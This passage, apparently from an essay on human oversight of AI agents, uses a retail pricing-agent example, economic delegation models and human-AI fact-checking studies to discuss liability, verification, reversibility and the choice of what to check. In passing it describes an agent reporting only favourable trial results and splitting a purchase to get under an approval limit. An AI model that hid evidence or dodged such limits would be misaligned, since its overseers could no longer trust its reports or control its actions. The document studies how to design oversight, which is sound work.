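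The opposing argument is that people with formal authority need a reason to use it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. The case still looks like a moral crumple zone, especially as the investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of its drivers. But a safety driver who couldn't be blamed for anything would have even less reason to watch the road.

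The earlier example, in which a pricing agent is right 95% of the time and a wrong plan causes a loss of 9, shows when each side is correct. Suppose the loss now falls on customers, perhaps because the plan misleads them about discounts. Making the executive pay for the loss raises her checking effort from 0.025 to 0.25 and reduces the expected harm to customers by 23%.

Now suppose that checking is 20 times as hard, because she has no analysts and only a few minutes. Liability still increases her effort tenfold, from 0.00125 to 0.0125, but the expected harm falls by only about 1%, even though she pays for nearly all of the damage. A developer that could make the agent right 97% of the time instead of 95% would reduce the harm by about 40%. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply,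 and here that may be the developer.

Making the company liable instead of the reviewer partly addresses both concerns, because the company decides how much time, staff and information she gets. Without liability, the company would gain about 0.0006 per plan by making her checks 20 times easier. If it had to pay for harm to customers, it would gain about 0.06, a hundred times as much, so it would have a much stronger reason to hire the analysts she needs.

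This works only if injured people find out what happened and claim. If customers claimed for only one harmful plan in ten, the company's gain would fall to about 0.002. OQ and the drivers had to sue to learn how companies had assessed them. Turki reports that the Commission's proposal would let employers resist some requests for personal data if a worker wanted the data as evidence in a dispute, which would make successful claims rarer still.

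## How a principal can keep real authority

A company that has to answer for its agent's plans wants the pricing executive to control them. To give her that control, the company has to change her situation, for example by making bad plans easier to reverse or giving her another source of information. Telling her to pay more attention won't achieve much, because she already checks the plans as much as is worthwhile for her.

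### Refusing until there is evidence

An uninformed executive can still protect herself in the way Aghion and Tirole describe in a footnote, by refusing to sign until the agent proves that its proposal wouldn't lose her money.

Suppose the agent proposes the principal's favourite plan 70% of the time, a worthless but harmless plan 20% of the time, and a harmful plan 10% of the time. The three plans are worth 1, 0 and −9 to her. Approving every proposal without checking gives her an average of −0.2. If the agent can always prove that a safe plan is safe, she can refuse any proposal that comes without proof. This raises her average to 0.7, and she only has to check the evidence.

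This works only with hard information. An agent with a harmful plan could also forecast that customers will stay, so the forecast doesn't help her. The results of a trial in ten stores, which the finance department can look up, might be enough. But such evidence may exist for only some of the safe plans. If it exists for half of them, she earns 0.35 and rejects many plans she would have liked.

Refusing a plan without evidence must also be better for her than signing it. When only half of the safe plans come with evidence, a plan without any has an 18% chance of being harmful, and signing it would lose her 1 on average. If keeping the old prices would lose her more than that, perhaps because suppliers' costs have jumped, she will sign plans without evidence, and the agent will no longer have to prove anything. The rule also covers only the harms she thought of in advance. For example, a trial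 in which customers stayed doesn't show whether the plan breaks a contract with a supplier.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a similar rule, "contract-first decomposition", for AI agents that pass tasks to one another and to people. Whoever delegates a task must first have a precise way to verify the result. If the task is too subjective or complex for that, the delegator splits it into parts until somebody can verify each one. This suits software, where each part can have its own automated test. It is riskier for prices, because several hundred price rises might each pass a test but together give the chain a reputation for being expensive. The researchers haven't tested their framework.

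### Letting the agent act first

If waiting for approval does too much harm, the executive can use Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, in which the agent acts first and she reverses only the mistakes that harm her more than a reversal would.

Suppose 20 of the agent's 100 plans are wrong for the principal and earn nothing. The right plan would have earned 0.5 in 16 of those cases and 3 in the other four, or 1 on average. The principal finds out about every mistake, but reversing a plan costs 1. She reverses the four plans where the right one would have earned 3, gaining 2 on each, and leaves the other 16 in place.

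| | Plans she overrules | Total earned |
|---|---|---|
| The agent needs her approval first | 20 | 100 |
| The agent acts and she can reverse it | 4 | 88 |
| The agent decides | 0 | 80 |

The principal earns the most by requiring approval in advance if waiting for it doesn't reduce the value of the plans. If waiting reduces their value by more than 12%, she does better to let the agent act first. With an AI agent, speed is the main reason to let it act first, since overruling it less often won't make it search harder.

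If reversing a decision costs the principal more than 3, she never does it, and the agent might as well have formal authority. The company can keep that cost down, for example by negotiating contracts that let it return to the old prices at a day's notice. But restoring the old price of coffee won't necessarily bring back customers who left under the new one.

Tomašev and colleagues would let the system reassign a failed task automatically if the effects of the failure can be undone. If they can't and the task is critical, the system would have to stop at once or ask a person. Agents would have standing permission to do routine, reversible work. For critical work, their permission would expire with the task, and they would sometimes need a person's approval as well.

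For the retail chain, verifiability and reversibility together might lead to rules like these:

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Marking down bread: the agent acts and software checks the results | Ordering stock: software checks the order before the agent sends it |
| Hard to verify | A new coffee price: the agent tries it in a few stores and people review the results | A ten-year supply contract: people decide |

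Someone has to keep this table up to date. A coffee price change that was easy to reverse last year may not be easy to reverse now if competitors' agents respond to it within minutes.

### Asking a second adviser

The executive could also consult someone besides the agent. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why hiring two advisers who take opposite sides can be better than hiring one neutral adviser.

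Suppose the chain can raise the price of coffee, cut it or leave it alone. A search for reasons to raise it succeeds half the time, and so does a search for reasons to cut it. If both searches succeed, the reasons cancel out and the price stays the same. The executive can reward an analyst only according to what she decides. An analyst who searches on one side has a 50% chance of changing the price. If he searches on both sides, his chance is still 50%, because the price changes only when exactly one search succeeds, so no bonus for changing the price will persuade him to do the second search. If she hires two analysts and pays one when the price rises and the other when it falls, each has a reason to search.

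*Partisan Advocates*, a later theory paper, lets the decision-maker pay for the information itself. It finds that partisan advisers are still cheaper to hire than impartial ones, especially when they argue against each other.

AI agents don't need bonuses, so this argument applies less to them. But an opposing adviser also makes it harder to hide evidence. If one agent's objective favours higher prices, it might report only the four store trials out of ten that succeeded. An agent with the opposite objective would benefit from reporting the six failures, provided it can see all the trial records, not just the first agent's summary.

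When neither adviser can prove anything, the direction of each one's bias matters a lot. *A Model of Expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, analyses a decision-maker who hears two such advisers in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, she learns no more than she could from the less biased one alone. If they are biased in opposite directions, she gains by consulting both, and she may even learn the whole truth if they can rebut each other. The pricing executive should therefore pair an agent that maximises margin with one that tries to keep customers. A second margin-maximising agent from another vendor would help her much less.

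Giving two agents opposite objectives doesn't protect the principal if both get the same facts wrong. They may have learned from much the same data or run on the same model. Suppose each agent picks the wrong one of two options 10% of the time. The table shows how reliable their agreement is if some of the errors come from a shared cause.

| Share of each agent's errors with a shared cause | How often they disagree | Error rate when they agree |
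|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 1.2% |
| Half | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| All | 0% | 10% |

If the two agents make all the same errors, they always agree. That may look reassuring, but the second opinion is worthless. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "cognitive monoculture", in which many agents depend on a few models or on similar safety training and fail together. The executive could test for shared errors by giving both agents 200 old decisions whose outcomes she knows. With each agent wrong on 10% of decisions, she would expect both to be wrong about twice if their errors were independent and 20 times if they were all shared. The test works only if neither agent has already seen the outcomes.

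### Helping people check

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several ways of using AI to help people check an AI system's work. Trained raters established which of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate. Online workers without that training judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly on average. The majority view of several workers was right 80.6% of the time, and an AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time.

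The AI fact-checker rated each sentence up to 50 times, and Jain and colleagues used the share of ratings that agreed to measure its confidence. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers' majority rating. Using the workers' ratings for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of workers different kinds of help from the fact-checker. These are the average results for individual workers on the 280 sentences:

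| What the workers saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations from sources | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% |
| Two AI arguments, one for each verdict | 64.9% |

Only the search results and quotations made a statistically significant difference. They helped workers when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Workers who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong they did significantly worse than workers with no help, because they relied on the AI too much.

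This suggests that the executive should look at the trial results and sales figures before she sees the agent's recommendation. But the fact-checker had nothing to gain by leaving out evidence, and software confirmed that its quotations were genuine. A pricing agent that chooses its own evidence might be less helpful.

The two opposing arguments may have failed to help for reasons that have little to do with debate itself. The same model wrote both, and it hadn't been trained to argue both sides. They were also twice as long as any other kind of help, so workers may have ignored them. Jain and colleagues cite other experiments in which debate helped when the debaters knew something the judge didn't, as a pricing agent usually would.

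Some workers could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus didn't improve overall accuracy. Among workers without help, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could easily be due to chance. The bonus did seem to help these workers with the sentences the AI had got wrong, where their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still relied on it too much. People may try harder to earn a bonus or avoid liability and still follow a convincing wrong answer.

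When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with search results and quotations, and took the majority view of several workers, overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Part of this gain probably came from practice, because earlier participants could take part again. In a later round, practised workers with no help reached 90.3%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the AI's verdict and confidence now made these workers less accurate.

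### Choosing what to check

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded students' work. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred looking for the AI's typical weaknesses, concentrating on borderline cases, or choosing answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The study examined how people experience the work and didn't measure how many errors each method would catch, though choosing answers because they are enjoyable to grade seems a poor way to find errors.

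An executive with limited time could reserve the important decisions for herself, check a few at random, or look briefly at all of them. Suppose she has 100 hours a year to review 100 decisions, and the agent is wrong about 5% of them. A mistake loses 50 on each of the ten large decisions and 1 on each of the 90 small ones. If the agent has made a mistake, she has an 18% chance of catching it in one hour and an 86% chance in ten.

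| How she spends her time | Expected loss from mistakes |
|---|---|
| Signs everything unread | 29.5 |
| Ten hours each on ten decisions picked at random | 26.9 |
| One hour on every decision | 24.2 |
| Ten hours on each of the ten large decisions | 7.9 |

Reserving the large decisions is by far the best use of her time here, but she learns nothing about the small ones. She could instead spend eight hours on each large decision and use the remaining 20 hours to examine four small ones at random. The expected loss would rise to 9.4, but she would have some chance of noticing if the small decisions started to go wrong.

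Aghion and Tirole observe that companies tend to keep long-term investment, advertising and union negotiations at head office, because a division manager may ignore how these affect other divisions or his successors. Companies tend to delegate manufacturing and purchasing. By the same logic, the executive should reserve decisions whose main effects lie outside the agent's objective, even if the sums are moderate. Her list has to be short, because everything on it takes her attention. Aghion and Tirole suggest requiring a higher rate of return from activities that head office runs itself, since the usual figures don't account for the attention they take.

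A principal can't keep real authority by reserving decisions for herself if the agent can influence which ones reach her. For example, an agent can avoid a $1 million limit on purchases by splitting a $1.5 million purchase into five orders of $300,000. The agent's confidence is also an imperfect guide to which decisions she should check. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that the fact-checker made about 236 errors, roughly 125 of them in the sentences it was more confident about, which no worker would have checked.

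Some problems can't be seen in any single decision, so Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they look for patterns over days or weeks. The executive might find nothing wrong with any one plan but notice over a year that regular customers are visiting less often.

The company can also ask for fewer approvals, since asking too often would encourage people to approve without thinking. Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting agents proceed without interruption on unimportant or predictable tasks, and requiring people to justify their approval when the system is uncertain or meets something unexpected.

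### Keeping people able to do the work

All these measures require someone who can recognise a bad plan. The company can keep a few pricing analysts, have them alternate between reviewing the agent's plans and building their own, and let them set prices in some stores without the agent's help. This stops checking from getting harder each year and preserves a way to set prices without the agent.

In the earlier illustration of declining skill, what the executive could earn without the agent fell from 0.25 to 0.03 per quarter over ten years. Suppose the agent fails once every 20 years and rebuilding the lost skill takes a year. If she had kept the skill, she would earn 0.22 more in each quarter of that year, or 0.88 in total, which averages 0.011 per quarter over the 20 years. People setting prices without the agent earn 0.56 less per quarter than the agent does, so this gain would offset the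 loss from letting them do it in about 2% of her stores. If the agent failed every five years, the gain would offset the loss in about 8%.

Nobody knows whether practising in 2% of stores would be enough. Those stores would also show her how customers respond to prices the agent didn't choose, which is useful even if the agent never fails.

Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest that a system should perhaps give people some tasks it would otherwise give to an AI agent, purely to maintain their skills. They also suggest that experts write down the reasons for their judgements, or imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. Aviation took a similar approach in 2013, when the US Federal Aviation Administration found an increase in handling errors and encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often.

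The evidence that practice works is mixed. In Jain and colleagues' study, workers' average accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds, although some weaker workers may have dropped out. But the Polish doctors' detection rates fell after their centres introduced AI, even though they were still doing many colonoscopies without it, so alternating between working with and without AI may not be enough to keep people attentive. The executive could plant errors to test whether her analysts can still find problems. The company could also force them to stay involved by deliberately using a less reliable agent, but then it would get worse plans for every store.

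### When these measures cost more than they save

Suppose that 99% of the agent's plans are right for the executive, and that a wrong one loses nine times as much as a right one earns. If checking costs her E², as before, being able to check adds only 0.0025 to a payoff of 0.90. A delay that reduced that payoff by 0.3% would outweigh the gain. If 95% of the plans were right, checking would be worth 25 times as much. An executive with good evidence that 99% of the plans are right would be foolish to hold up every one for review, and she could hardly justify keeping a team of analysts just to check them.

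Human review can also introduce errors. If Jain and colleagues had replaced all the fact-checker's ratings with the workers' majority view, they would have made about 136 more mistakes across the 1,918 sentences. Even with AI help, workers who rated every sentence were less accurate than the AI alone.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that some tasks are too simple and unimportant to justify the cost of safeguards. But they want some checks to be compulsory, such as those on financial transactions and health data, because agents that compete on price and speed may otherwise skip them. A check can be worthwhile for the people it protects even if it isn't worth the money to the company.

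The argument for dropping safeguards also depends on the 99% figure staying accurate. If it fell to 85% without anyone noticing, the executive would lose an average of 0.5 on each plan she signed. The risk is small when decisions have quick, visible results. A store that marks down bread can count the unsold loaves at closing time, so its evidence about the agent is never more than a day old. But if a pricing plan slowly drives away regular customers, the chain could report good margins for several quarters after the agent had stopped serving it well.
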